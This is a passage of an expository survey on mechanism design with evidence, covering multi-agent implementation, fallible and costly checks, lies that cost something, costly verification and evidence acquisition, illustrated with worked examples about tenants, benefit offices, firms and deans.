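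No single certificate exposes both of the tenant's possible lies, so the landlord has to hear her claim before he chooses which certificate to show. The benefit office solved a similar problem by asking for one of two letters at random and fining anyone who couldn't show it. The court needs neither a coin toss nor a fine, because the landlord knows from the tenant's claim which certificate to show.

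### How many rounds a hearing needs

A court could also let the two sides take turns, with each showing evidence in answer to the other's. Bull and Watson prove that this achieves nothing extra if each person shows evidence only once. Three stages are always enough:

1. Each agent privately reports her type to the principal.
2. The principal sends each agent a private message.
3. All the agents show their evidence at the same time.

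In effect, the principal runs the longer procedure on the agents' behalf. She uses their reports to work out what each would have done, then privately tells each agent when he would have had to present evidence. If an agent presents something unexpected, she works out how the others would have reacted. A liar therefore gets only what he could have got in the longer procedure. If all the agents know the same facts, the second stage is unnecessary and they can report publicly.

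One stage is enough when evidence is normal. If the landlord had time to show both certificates, the court could ask him for both.

Forges and Koessler study a setting in which no principal chooses the outcome. The players send messages and certificates to a mediator, who can only pass on information and give advice, and each player then chooses his own action. An equilibrium of a game with such a mediator is called a *communication equilibrium*. Bull and Watson report that players who can send one document per round over many rounds can achieve the same outcomes as players who can send any set of documents in a single round. They also report that a single round is enough when evidence is normal.

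### When everyone tells the same lie

So far, a mechanism has counted as successful if at least one equilibrium gives the right outcome. With several agents, this standard can be too weak. Suppose the court fines both sides $1,000 whenever their accounts differ and otherwise believes them. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is any lie that both sides tell. If both say that the landlord has two certificates when he has one, the tenant loses $100, but she would lose more if she alone told the truth.

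The driver's neighbour creates the same difficulty. If she hides her licence and he says that she doesn't drive, she gets the car she wants. A neighbour who wishes her well has no reason to tell the truth.

Full implementation rules out such cases by requiring every equilibrium to give the desired outcome. Eric Maskin worked out what this requires without evidence, in a paper that circulated from 1977. Let the *state* s be the facts that all the agents know and the principal doesn't, and let f(s) be the outcome she wants in that state. *Maskin monotonicity* requires that whenever f(s) and f(s′) differ, there is some agent i and some outcome a with

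u_i(f(s), s) ≥ u_i(a, s) and u_i(a, s′) > u_i(f(s), s′).

For example, a town wants a bridge if its river doesn't flood and a ferry if it does. Ann, a resident, has the same preferences. Suppose the river floods but everyone else says it doesn't. Ann can object and ask for the ferry. The town can believe her because she would prefer the bridge if the others were telling the truth.

Now suppose the town wants a tunnel if the river floods, and every resident always likes the tunnel least. If everyone says that the river floods when it doesn't, nobody can object convincingly, because a resident like Ann would ask for something other than the tunnel whether or not the river flooded.

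The condition is necessary because, in any equilibrium that gives f(s) in state s, each agent likes f(s) at least as much as anything else she could get by acting differently. If this is still true in state s′, the same behaviour is an equilibrium there too, so the principal gets f(s) in both states. Maskin also showed that the condition is sufficient if there are at least three agents and f has *no veto power*, which means that f chooses any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, like best.

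Under his theorem, therefore, the principal cannot treat two states differently if everyone's preferences are the same in both. That excludes most of the problems that evidence is meant to solve. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give the example of a personal injury trial. The plaintiff always wants more compensation and the defendant always wants to pay less, however bad the injury is. Without evidence, the judge can implement only a fixed award.

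### Using evidence instead of preferences

Ben-Porath and Lipman replace Maskin's condition with *measurability*: if every agent has the same evidence in two states, f must assign the same outcome to both. This is necessary when preferences don't change with the state, because the agents then face the same choices and payoffs in both states, and so the equilibria are the same. They show that measurability is also sufficient if the principal can use money.

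Suppose a firm may have polluted a field. If it has, it holds a laboratory report that proves the pollution. The firm and its neighbour both know the truth, and the principal wants the firm to clean the field only if it is polluted. Cleaning would cost the firm $100,000 and is worth $60,000 to the neighbour whether or not the field is polluted. If the principal just asks them, the firm will say "clean" and hide any report, and the neighbour will say "polluted".

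In Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism, the firm first says whether the field is polluted. The neighbour can then accept this or challenge it. After a challenge, the firm can show its report. The decision about cleaning always follows the firm's original claim, and a challenge affects only who pays what:

| Firm's claim | After a challenge, the firm shows | Firm | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | the report | pays $150,000 | receives $150,000 |
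| "Clean" | nothing | pays $150,001 | pays $150,000 |
| "Polluted" | the report | pays $150,000 | pays $150,000 |
| "Polluted" | nothing | pays $150,001 | receives $150,000 |

Once the neighbour challenges, the firm can no longer affect the cleaning decision, and showing the report saves it $1. It therefore shows the report if it has one, even though this proves that it lied. The neighbour can predict this, so he challenges only false claims. A firm that falsely says "clean" saves $100,000 on cleaning but loses $150,000, so it tells the truth and nobody pays anything.

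The principal only has to know how much is at stake, so that she can set the fines high enough. She doesn't need to know the agents' preferences, and they don't need to know each other's. This mechanism also works without normality. If the principal is dividing up goods and every agent is due a share of a divisible good, she can withhold goods instead of imposing fines.

The mechanism requires the agents to trust each other's reasoning. If the neighbour mistakenly challenges an honest firm, both lose $150,000. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* also warns that mechanisms in which agents reason backwards through several stages may fail if the agents are slightly unsure of the state.

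### What happens without money

Kartik and Tercieux combine evidence and preferences in a condition called *evidence monotonicity*. Suppose the true state is s′ but the agents behave as if it were s, and no preferences have changed in the way that Maskin's condition requires. The principal can then avoid the wrong outcome only in one of two ways:

- Some agent can't keep up the pretence, because in s he would show evidence that he doesn't have in s′.
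- Some agent has evidence in s′ that he wouldn't have in s, and there is something he would like better than f(s) as a reward for showing it.

Without money, the principal can't make the polluting firm clean up. If everyone says "clean", only the firm can prove otherwise, and it has no reason to because it already has the outcome it likes best. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism, the firm has a reason to show the report because doing so saves it $1.

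The condition also shows why more witnesses wouldn't help the court if everyone had to speak at once. Suppose the landlord shows his gas certificate when he has both certificates. If he has only the gas certificate, everyone can still behave as if he had both, and nobody can show any evidence they lacked when he had both. The court then reaches the same judgment in the two states, however many people without documents know the truth.

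With at least three agents and no veto power, evidence monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary for implementation. For example, suppose at least three workers share a bonus according to their output. Each can hide some of her output but can't show more than she made. The principal can then implement any way of dividing the bonus that never gives all of it to one person.

Kartik and Tercieux also compare this with the case in which the principal can decide what evidence the agents show. With three or more agents, this power gives the principal no advantage if, in every state and for every outcome, at least two agents would prefer a different outcome, whereas with a single agent it was sometimes valuable.

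### Removing the number contest

Ben-Porath and Lipman's second mechanism needs only tiny payments, but it requires three agents and normal evidence. Each agent simultaneously names a state, shows evidence, asks for an outcome and writes down a whole number. If all the agents name the same state and show all the evidence they would have in it, the principal chooses the outcome for that state. If one agent proves that the others are lying, the outcome stays the same, but they pay him a small reward. If no two agents name the same state and show all the evidence they would have in it, the agent with the largest number gets the outcome he asked for and collects the reward.

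This last rule removes unwanted equilibria, because anyone who loses the contest would rather have named a larger number. Economists have long criticised such *integer games* for working only by leaving people with no best choice. *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, by Banerjee, Chen and Sun, shows that the principal doesn't need an integer game. Each agent names a state and shows one piece of evidence. If evidence is normal and the principal knows how much is at stake, this mechanism implements every measurable function with two or more agents, even if the agents randomise.

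In the paper's example, a government consults a building firm and an environmental organisation about a project. The threat to the environment is low, medium or high. The firm always wants to build as much as possible, and the organisation always wants to build as little as possible. They have the following evidence:

| | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can prove | nothing | that it isn't low | that it is high |
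| Organisation can prove | nothing | nothing | that it is high |

Suppose the threat is medium and money is scaled so that no change of outcome is worth more than $1 to either of them. The mechanism deals with three kinds of lie in turn.

If the organisation says "low", the firm can disprove this. The organisation would then have to pay the firm $5, so it doesn't tell this lie.

If either agent claims the threat is high, nobody can disprove it. But both agents could prove it if it were true, and neither does. The mechanism fines an agent $2 for a claim that lacks the evidence the agents would have if it were true. Whenever any claim lacks such evidence, the mechanism also imposes a smaller fine on each agent, which shrinks as the evidence that agent presents rules out more states. Both agents therefore present all their evidence, so the truth is fully supported and the liar can avoid the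 $2 fine by switching to it.

If the firm says "low", only the firm can disprove it. The fine for withholding evidence makes the firm prove that the threat isn't low, and the organisation then has to name a state that matches this proof. The firm's claim and the organisation's claim now imply different things about the firm's evidence, so the firm pays $1. It does better to say "medium". The mechanism does not fine the firm directly for contradicting itself, since the firm might then withhold the proof.

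In equilibrium, both agents tell the truth and nobody pays a fine. With three agents, the principal can pass all the fines from one agent to another, and if she can also use lotteries, she can make the fines as small as she likes. With two agents, some fines leave both worse off, which is a problem for a private contract because they would rather renegotiate than pay.

### When agents don't know what others can prove

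These mechanisms assume that everyone knows what evidence each agent has in each state. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) considers agents who know the state but not what evidence the others have.

One example is a lawsuit in which the damage is low, medium or high. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damage. She has it with probability 0.6 if the damage is medium and 0.4 if it is high. The defendant knows how bad the damage is but has no documents.

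The court still can't give different awards for medium and high damage, even though the plaintiff has her document with probability 0.6 when the damage is medium and 0.4 when it is high. When the damage is medium, she can claim that it is high and hide the document one-third of the times she has it. She then shows it with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, as if the damage were high. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*. When the damage is high, she can't imitate medium damage, because she would have to show the document more often than she has it.

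They prove that the principal can implement f exactly when f assigns the same outcome to states s and s′ whenever the agents can perfectly imitate s′ in s and no evidence that might exist in s could disprove s′. This condition is necessary because the principal sees the same pattern of behaviour in both states, and no agent in s has any evidence that he might not also have in s′.

A small change makes it possible to separate medium from high damage. Suppose that when the damage is high, the plaintiff has a scan proving it 1% of the time. She never has one when it is medium. If both sides falsely say that the damage is high, nobody can disprove it, but the defendant can profit from a bet. He wins 1 cent if the plaintiff shows no scan and pays $1 if she does. If the damage really were high and she showed all her evidence, he would lose on average:

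0.99 × $0.01 − 0.01 × $1 = −$0.0001.

If the damage is medium, he wins 1 cent every time. His willingness to bet therefore reveals the lie, though no single document does. The mechanism uses a bet like this to start a series of cross-checks that lead the agents back to telling the truth.

The theorem holds for two or more agents with any preferences, as long as the principal knows a limit on how much the outcome matters to them. It assumes that the agents can show all their evidence at once, that each agent's evidence is independent of the others' given the state, and that the principal can use payments out of equilibrium. In an extension, the agents may be slightly unsure of the state. The principal can still get the right outcomes if the other agents' information almost reveals what each agent knows, but she may have to make small payments in equilibrium.

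### When nobody else knows the facts

Applicants for public housing usually know little about each other, so they can't expose each other's lies. In *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, Huang and Lee (2026) ask which priority rules an authority can apply when each applicant can prove things only about herself.

Suppose the authority ranks disabled applicants with a clean tenancy record first, people with only one of the two second, and everyone else last. Applicants can show a disability document or a tenancy clearance, but the authority can't read the two together, so a disabled applicant with a clean record can't prove that she belongs in the first group. Accepting the disability document would also let in disabled people with a bad record, and accepting the clearance would let in people who aren't disabled.

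Huang and Lee prove that a ranking works exactly when the authority can check every cutoff, meaning that everyone above the cutoff has evidence that nobody below it could produce. The authority then treats each document as if it came from the lowest-ranked person who could have submitted it. In this example, the authority can check the cutoff between the second and last groups, because either document is enough to show that an applicant belongs above it, but it can't check the cutoff between the first and second groups. The smallest change that makes the ranking work is to merge the first two groups. Comparing all the applicants' documents doesn't help, because one person's documents aren't evidence about another's record.

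An authority can also reserve some homes for disabled applicants and others for people with a clean record. It then only has to check eligibility for each reserve, which takes one document if people can apply to each separately. But a reserve for disabled people with a clean record would need the same joint proof as the top group in the ranking.

Better documents don't make reserves and points systems equivalent. Suppose one reserve is for disabled people with a clean record and another is for homeless people with a clean record. Some people qualify only for the first and others only for the second, so no points system can reproduce both reserves with cutoffs on a single scale. Huang and Lee show that such cutoffs can reproduce a set of reserves only if the eligible groups are nested, meaning that of any two groups, one contains the other.

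Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much the principal must know when agents have no documents. Green and Laffont showed in 1977 that no mechanism with dominant strategies can always choose the most valuable option, leave nobody worse off and avoid an outside subsidy. Nakamura keeps these goals but lets the principal learn something about the total gain available before choosing a mechanism.

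Take two landowners who could settle a boundary dispute. Suppose the principal pays each of them whatever the other says the settlement is worth to him, minus $5,000. An owner then ends up with the total gain minus $5,000, so she wants the best settlement and has no reason to lie. The result depends on how large the total gain is:

| Total gain | Each owner ends up with | Money needed or left over |
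|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | −$1,000 | $6,000 left over |
| $8,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 left over |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | none |
| $12,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 needed |

This mechanism meets all three goals if the total gain is between $5,000 and $10,000. The principal needs to know only that the total lies in this range, and she can adjust the $5,000 to suit other ranges. If she also wants no money left over, she has to know the exact total. Nakamura proves that no strictly coarser version of this information is enough in either case. With n people, the total must lie between (n − 1)/n of some figure and that figure itself, so the principal needs more precise information as the number of people grows.

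## What if checks can fail or lies are only costly?

Under Green and Laffont's M(θ), every lie is either free or impossible. Most real lies are neither, because an examiner might miss a false answer, and a forged letter costs money.

### Lies that may be caught

Suppose a claimant would gain 5 by lying, and the benefit office catches one liar in five. A liar who gets caught loses the gain and pays a fine F. A lie is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2F on average, so the office deters it with any fine of at least 20. For a gain G and a detection probability p, the fine must satisfy

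F ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

If the office catches only one liar in a hundred, the fine rises to 495. The formula assumes that a liar who is caught forfeits her gain. If she keeps it, an office that catches one liar in five needs a fine of 25 instead of 20.

It also assumes that the office never punishes an honest person. If the office wrongly fines one honest claimant in ten, an honest claimant pays 0.1F on average. The fine then has to be at least 40 to deter the lie, and at that minimum, honest claimants lose 4 on average.

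Caragiannis, Elkind, Szegedy and Yu turned to fallible checks in *Mechanism Design* after finding that some strict limits on lying do not help. Suppose a voter can misreport her ranking only by swapping two neighbouring candidates. They prove that Gibbard's theorem still holds, so if at least three candidates can each win, any voting rule that never rewards such a swap lets one voter dictate the result. A series of swaps can turn any ranking into any other, so a rule that never rewards a single swap never rewards a larger lie either.

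In a model of fallible checks, an agent can report any type, but the principal catches each lie with some probability. The outcome follows the report even if the principal later discovers the lie, but a liar who is caught loses her payment and may owe a fine. For example, a computing centre assigns work according to the speed that a machine's owner reports. The centre can check only once whether the machine is still running. By then it has already assigned the work, but it can still refuse to pay if it catches a lie.

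Caragiannis and colleagues show that if every lie has some chance of detection, payments can make any social choice function truthfully implementable, even without fines. The principal raises everyone's payment by the same amount, P, and withholds it from anyone she catches lying. If a lie gains an agent 5 and is detected 20% of the time, it costs the agent 0.2P on average, so P = 25 is enough. If some lies are never detected, the test for cycles of lies described earlier still applies, but only to cycles made up entirely of those lies.

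Paying every honest agent 25 to prevent a lie worth 5 is expensive. The principal could recover the money by collecting a deposit of 25 in advance, if agents can afford it and have to take part. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that a principal who can punish without limit does about as well with fallible checks as with perfect ones, so the quality of a check matters mainly when punishment is limited.

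### Choosing which test to give

In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, the principal can give the agent one test from a set of pass–fail tests. An agent of type θ who tries to pass test τ succeeds with probability π(τ|θ). Any agent can fail on purpose, and the principal can't tell when one does. The agent reports her type, the principal chooses a test, and the outcome depends on the report and the test result. Because the report is separate from the test, a version of the revelation principle holds, so the principal can restrict attention to mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly and tries to pass.

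She still has to decide which test to give. Return to the three claimants who can walk 80, 130 and 180 metres, but replace the strict 50-metre limit on lies with a gradual one. The chance of passing the test for a given distance halves with every 50 metres between that distance and the true one:

| Claimant can walk | Passes the 80 m test | Passes the 130 m test | Passes the 180 m test |
|---|---|---|---|
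| 80 m | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 130 m | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 180 m | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the office gives the 80-metre test to people who say they can walk 130 metres. It could instead give them the 130-metre test and toss a coin to decide whether a pass counts. Someone who can walk 130 metres succeeds half the time under either procedure. Someone who can walk 180 metres but claims 130 passes the new test half the time and then wins half the tosses, so she still succeeds a quarter of the time. Someone who can walk 80 metres and makes the same claim now succeeds a quarter of the time instead of always. The office can therefore switch tests without tempting anyone to lie.

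In general, test τ is *more θ-discerning* than test ψ if the principal can convert results on τ into results on ψ so that type θ is exactly as likely to pass as on ψ, and no other type is more likely to pass than on ψ. She counts a pass on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k₁, and a fail on τ as a pass on ψ with probability k₀, where k₁ ≥ k₀ so that nobody gains by failing on purpose. A test is *most θ-discerning* if it is more θ-discerning than every other test.

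If each type has a most discerning test, the principal loses nothing by always giving each type that test, whatever her goal. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that if she always gives some type a test that isn't most discerning for that type, there are preferences and a goal for which she could do better with different tests.

When every type has such a test, a single function called the *authentication rate* can replace the whole set of tests. It gives the probability α(θ′|θ) that type θ passes the most discerning test for θ′. Not every table of probabilities can serve as an authentication rate. Suppose each type does at least as well on her own test as on any other, and nobody does better than she does on her test. The table then qualifies exactly when

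α(θ₃|θ₂) × α(θ₂|θ₁) ≤ α(θ₃|θ₁) × α(θ₂|θ₂) for all θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃.

If everyone always passes her own test, the last factor is 1. The condition then requires a direct lie to be at least as likely to succeed as two independent smaller lies that end at the same claim both succeeding. The walking tests meet this condition because the chance that both smaller lies succeed is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is no more than the direct lie's chance of 1/4.

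If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the nested range condition. Normality is also a special case. If each test is a request for a particular document, a type's maximal evidence is the document requested in her most discerning test.

So a strict 50-metre limit violates the condition, because success drops suddenly from certain to impossible, while a gradual check can satisfy it. But the gradual check isn't better for the office. With the strict limit, the office could pay the claimants at 80 and 130 metres and refuse the one at 180. With the gradual check and no fines, the claimant at 180 metres passes as the one at 130 half the time, so if the office always pays the claimant at 130, it must give the one at 180 at least an even chance of the grant.

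### Charging more to people who value the good more

Ball and Kattwinkel apply the authentication rate to a seller who can imperfectly check a buyer's market segment. They assume that the segment determines how much the buyer values the good.

Suppose the good costs nothing to make and buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Without checks, the best price is $50, and the seller earns $25 per potential buyer. Now suppose the seller tests the value each buyer reports. A buyer whose report is off by d dollars passes with probability e^(−d/100), or about 90% when she is off by $10. A buyer who fails gets nothing and pays nothing, because she is free to walk away.

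Their formula then gives a cutoff of about $43. Every buyer with a higher value gets the good, at a price that rises with her value from $43 to $57. A buyer who values it at $100 gains $43.30 by telling the truth. If she claimed a value of $90, she would pay only about $53, but she would fail the test one time in ten, so her average gain would fall to $42.80.

Without checks, a buyer whose value is v has to be left with a rent of one dollar for every dollar between the cutoff v\* and v. With checks, each of those dollars counts only as much as her chance of passing as someone with that value:

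rent(v) = ∫ α(z|v) dz, from z = v\* to z = v.

Smaller rents raise the seller's revenue to about $27 per potential buyer. If the tests were ten times as precise, so that a buyer passed as someone whose value differed by $10 only 37% of the time, prices would range from $10 to $90 and revenue would be $41.50. A seller who knew every buyer's value could earn $50.

### Lies that cost something

A lie can also be expensive without any risk of detection. Kephart and Conitzer (2016), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs*, let c(θ, θ′) be the cost to type θ of reporting θ′, with honesty free. If every cost is zero, this is ordinary mechanism design. If every cost is either zero or infinite, Green and Laffont's message correspondence reappears:

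M(θ) = {θ′ : c(θ, θ′) = 0}.

Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives the example of a seller with a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants to accept it unless it is rotten, but she sees only how it looks, and the seller can alter that with dyes and scents:

| The crate is | Cost to make it look fresh | Cost to make it look decent | Cost to make it look rotten |
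|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale is worth 20 to the seller. If the buyer accepts whatever looks fresh or decent, the seller spends 10 to make rotten produce look decent and still gains 10. The buyer should therefore accept only what looks fresh. The seller then spends 10 to make decent produce look fresh, but won't spend the 30 needed to do the same for rotten produce. This is the same problem as the benefit office's, except that the seller now wastes 10 on the lie the buyer relies on.

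Whether the buyer needs that lie depends on how much a sale is worth. If it were worth less than 10, the seller wouldn't disguise rotten produce, and the honest rule would work. If it were worth more than 30, he would make rotten produce look fresh, and neither rule would work. With infinite costs, by contrast, increasing the value of a sale never makes another lie possible.

The buyer could also pay for honesty, as the benefit office did when it offered cars. The buyer would give the seller 10 for each crate that looks rotten and accept the rest.

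Kephart and Conitzer work out when honest reports are enough for all preferences and goals. Suppose θ₂ used to get her outcome by reporting θ₃. In an honest mechanism she reports θ₂ and saves c(θ₂, θ₃), so the principal can reduce her payment by that amount and leave her as well off as before. Now consider θ₁. She used to be able to get the same outcome by reporting θ₃, at a cost of c(θ₁, θ₃). She can now get it by reporting θ₂, which costs her c(θ₁, θ₂) plus the reduction in the payment. This is no cheaper than before if

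c(θ₁, θ₃) ≤ c(θ₁, θ₂) + c(θ₂, θ₃).

This is the *triangle inequality*, which requires a direct lie to cost no more than the total for two smaller lies that lead to the same report. When every lie costs either zero or infinity, it becomes the nested range condition. The crate violates it because making rotten produce look fresh costs 30 directly but only 10 + 10 through two smaller lies.

The exact condition depends on what the principal can change when she moves to an honest mechanism:

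| What can change | When honest reports are always enough |
|---|---|
| Neither payments nor how well off each type is | Every cost is zero or infinite, and the nested range condition holds |
| Payments only | The triangle inequality holds |
| Payments and how well off each type is | The triangle inequality holds, except where no chain of finite-cost lies leads from θ₂ to θ₁ |
| How well off each type is, but not payments | c(θ₁, θ₃) ≤ c(θ₁, θ₂) whenever θ₂ can report θ₃ at a finite cost |

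The condition in the last row, for a principal without money, is very demanding. She can't take back what θ₂ saves by being honest, so θ₁ may be able to reach θ₂'s outcome at a lower cost. If every lie has a finite cost, the condition requires that all of a given type's lies cost that type the same. In most applications, bigger lies probably cost more, so a principal without money can't count on honest reports to achieve everything she could achieve otherwise.

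Kephart illustrates the exception in the third row with a city that stocks a food bank in each district. The city wants people in the north to eat high-fibre food, which they value at 1. They value the protein in the western food bank at 9, and the trip there costs them 2. The city can keep them in the north by paying 6 to anyone who uses the northern food bank, since 1 + 6 = 9 − 2. People from other districts can't get to the north, so the offer attracts nobody else.

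Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extend the results to signals that don't name a type, such as years of education. No level of education is the "truthful" one, so they ask when an employer can fix in advance which level each type should choose. Kephart also points out that costs weaken the case for asking people to show all their evidence, because someone who could prove everything about herself may find the cost of doing so too high and choose not to participate.

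### When the principal pays to check

An office may also be able to find out the truth whenever it wants, but only by paying for an investigation. Robert Townsend began the study of this problem in 1979 with loans. A borrower knows what her business earned, and the lender can pay to find out. The lender must ask for the same repayment after every report he doesn't check, because the borrower would otherwise choose whichever unchecked report led to the smallest repayment. If that repayment is $50, a borrower who says she earned only $30 can pay less, but the lender has to check some of these claims, or everyone would make them.

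Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study costly checks without monetary transfers. The dean again has one post to give to either history or physics. The departments now have no documents, but the dean can learn exactly how much a candidate is worth to her at a cost of c = 0.02. Each candidate's value v is drawn independently and uniformly between 1 and 2.

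The dean could always check the department that reports the higher value and give it the post if the report is true. Nobody would gain by lying, but she would pay for a check every time. She can avoid some of these checks by favouring one department, say history. If physics reports a value below a cutoff v\*, history gets the post without a check. Otherwise she checks the department that reports the higher value, as before.

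Honesty is still optimal. If physics reports a low value, history gets the post whatever history reports. In every other case, a department can win only by passing a check, so a false report doesn't help.

To find the best cutoff, suppose physics reports x. If the dean gives history the post without a check, she expects E(v). If she compares the two and checks the higher report, she expects E max(v, x) − c. The cutoff is the value of x at which she is indifferent:

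E(v) = E max(v, v\*) − c.

Here E(v) is 1.5. Replacing v with v\* whenever v is lower raises the average by (v\* − 1)²/2, so

1.5 = 1.5 + (v\* − 1)²/2 − 0.02.

This gives (v\* − 1)² = 0.04 and v\* = 1.2. If physics reports 1.1, comparing the candidates would raise the expected value of the appointment by only 0.005, which is less than the 0.02 cost of a check.

The cutoff rises with the cost of checking:

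| Cost of a check | Cutoff v\* | How often the dean checks | Her payoff if she always checks | Her payoff with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.647 | 1.649 |
| 0.125 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.542 | 1.583 |
| 0.5 | 2 | never | 1.167 | 1.5 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no mechanism does better, however many rounds of reports and checks it allows. When the departments differ, the principal does best to favour one whose candidate is costlier to check, is likely to be better, or has a less uncertain value. A favoured agent may still rarely win. In one of their examples, the favoured agent is worth 1 on average and is very expensive to check, while the other is worth between 0.99 and 1.99 and can be checked almost for free. The favoured agent gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time, but it would do no better if the principal favoured the other agent.

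The dean has to commit to this rule because her checks never uncover a lie. Suppose physics honestly reports 1.8 and history honestly reports 1.4. The dean expects the check to confirm the 1.8, so she would rather give physics the post without checking and save the 0.02. But if the departments knew that she would skip the check, both would report 2. She needed no commitment when the departments held the evidence, because she loses nothing by looking at a document.

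The rule also depends on the dean's power to deny the post to a liar. In *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), a principal learns the truth only after awarding a prize and can impose only a limited penalty. Suppose the penalty destroys 60% of the prize's value. A weak candidate who lies and wins keeps the other 40%, so she will be honest only if honesty gives her at least 40% of a strong candidate's chance of winning. With many candidates, the best rule draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it.

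### Evidence that the agent has to find

So far, an agent's type has determined what she can show. But a company division that wants money for a new product may first have to test a prototype, and it doesn't know how the test will turn out. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) study agents who know their type but must act to obtain evidence, with uncertain results.

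In general, the principal may need a long procedure. The agent reports her type, the principal recommends a way to look for evidence, and the agent looks. She then reports what she found, the principal asks for one item, the agent shows an item, and the principal decides. The steps between looking and showing an item are unnecessary if a version of normality holds, which requires that every collection of evidence an agent might end up with contains one item that nobody could have without having the rest. The principal can then make a standing request for that item, so the agent doesn't need to report what she found.

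When evidence is random, an item that proves the agent's type may not prove what other evidence she has. Suppose type 1 always obtains a hospital letter and half the time also obtains an employer's letter, while type 2 obtains only an employer's letter. The hospital letter proves that an agent is type 1, but not that she also has an employer's letter.

This can matter to the principal. Suppose type 1 prefers a car to cash and type 2 prefers cash to a car. The principal wants to give type 2 the car and give type 1 an even chance of each. The principal can do this by giving the car to anyone who shows the employer's letter and cash to anyone who shows the hospital letter. Type 1 has the employer's letter half the time and shows it whenever she has it.

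The principal can't reach this goal if she asks people with both letters for the hospital letter. The employer's letter must always lead to the car, or type 2 would use it to get cash. People with both letters will therefore show the hospital letter only if it also gets them the car. But then type 1 will claim to have both letters even when she has only the hospital letter, so she will always get the car.

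The principal may also be able to simplify how the agent looks for evidence. In another example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, an employee can demonstrate her productivity in many ways, some riskier than others. The results must equal her true productivity on average, though she can hide part of a good result. The researchers show that the employer can always ask for a demonstration whose result is certain.

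To see why, suppose the employer asks someone with a productivity of 10 for a demonstration that is equally likely to show 0 or 20. He could instead ask her to show exactly 10, then toss a coin to decide whether to treat the result as 0 or 20. Her prospects would be the same. An employee with a productivity of 6 could imitate her with a demonstration that shows 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The employer would then treat the result as 20 with probability 0.3 and as 0 with probability 0.7. That averages 6, so the second employee could have produced the same results under the original rule, and the change gives her no new reason to lie. For pass-fail tests, this way of comparing demonstrations gives the same ranking as Ball and Kattwinkel's.

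Agents may also have to look for evidence to learn about themselves. The 2025 survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues describes a model by Chade and Pram in which students decide whether to take a costly admissions test. Students who expect to do badly don't take it, and they are better off if everyone who does has to reveal the score, because students who failed then can't pretend they never took the test.

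The survey also describes its authors' 2024 model, in which a principal has one good to allocate among several agents. Each agent can pay to learn and prove her value to the principal, which she doesn't know at first. The principal would like to see everyone's evidence, but agents won't pay for it if their chance of winning the good is too low.

Suppose there are two departments, the post is worth 1 to each, and providing evidence costs 0.6. If both always had to provide evidence, each would get the post half the time and lose 0.1 on average, so neither would take part. In the best mechanism, the dean approaches them in random order. If the first proves a value above a cutoff, it gets the post and the dean doesn't ask the other. Otherwise, she asks the second department and gives the post to the better candidate.

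With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cutoff of 2/3 makes a request just worth accepting. The dean makes 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 requests on average and always gives the post to a department she has asked, so a department that receives a request wins with probability 1/(5/3) = 0.6. Her average payoff is about 0.66, almost as high as the 0.667 she would get if she always saw both candidates' evidence.

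But she mustn't tell a department whether it is first or second. The first has only a 56% chance of winning, so it would refuse to pay for the evidence if it knew its position. The second has a 67% chance, which is more than it needs to be willing to pay. If neither knows its position, each expects a 60% chance, and both are willing to pay.

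## How hard is it to find the best mechanism?

The examples so far have few enough types to solve by hand. A lender or a university may face thousands of types and need a computer to find the best mechanism. How long the computation takes depends mostly on whether the principal can restrict her search to honest mechanisms.

### One constraint for each lie

Suppose 100 people apply to a benefit office for a grant. Fifty had to leave their jobs because of illness, and each has a letter from a hospital and another from a former employer. Thirty are ill but still employed, so they have only the hospital letter. The other 20 also had to leave their jobs because of illness, but they have lost both letters. Claimants can leave out letters but can't forge them. The office wants to pay everyone except the 30 who still have jobs.

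Let p₂, p₁ and p₀ be the chances that the office pays someone with two letters, one letter or none. It wants to minimise the expected number of mistakes,

50(1 − p₂) + 30p₁ + 20(1 − p₀),

and an honest mechanism must satisfy one constraint for each lie that somebody could tell:

- p₂ ≥ p₁, because someone with both letters could show only the hospital letter.
- p₂ ≥ p₀, because she could also show nothing.
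- p₁ ≥ p₀, because someone with only the hospital letter could hide it.

Each chance must also lie between 0 and 1. This is a *linear programme* because the unknowns enter the goal and the constraints only through weighted sums. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with many thousands of unknowns. Here it is best to pay only people with two letters, which makes 20 mistakes. If the office also paid people without papers, it would avoid those 20 mistakes, but it would have to pay the 30 people with one letter too.

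With more outcomes, the unknowns are the probabilities p(x|θ) that type θ gets outcome x. The constraints are

Σₓ p(x|θ) u(x, θ) ≥ Σₓ p(x|θ′) u(x, θ) for every θ′ in M(θ).

For a thousand types and two outcomes, this gives 2,000 unknowns and at most 999,000 constraints of this kind.

The letters satisfy the nested range condition, so the office could not do better by letting people lie. When the condition fails, the programme still finds the best mechanism in which everyone tells the truth, but one in which some people lie may do better, as in the original three-type example.

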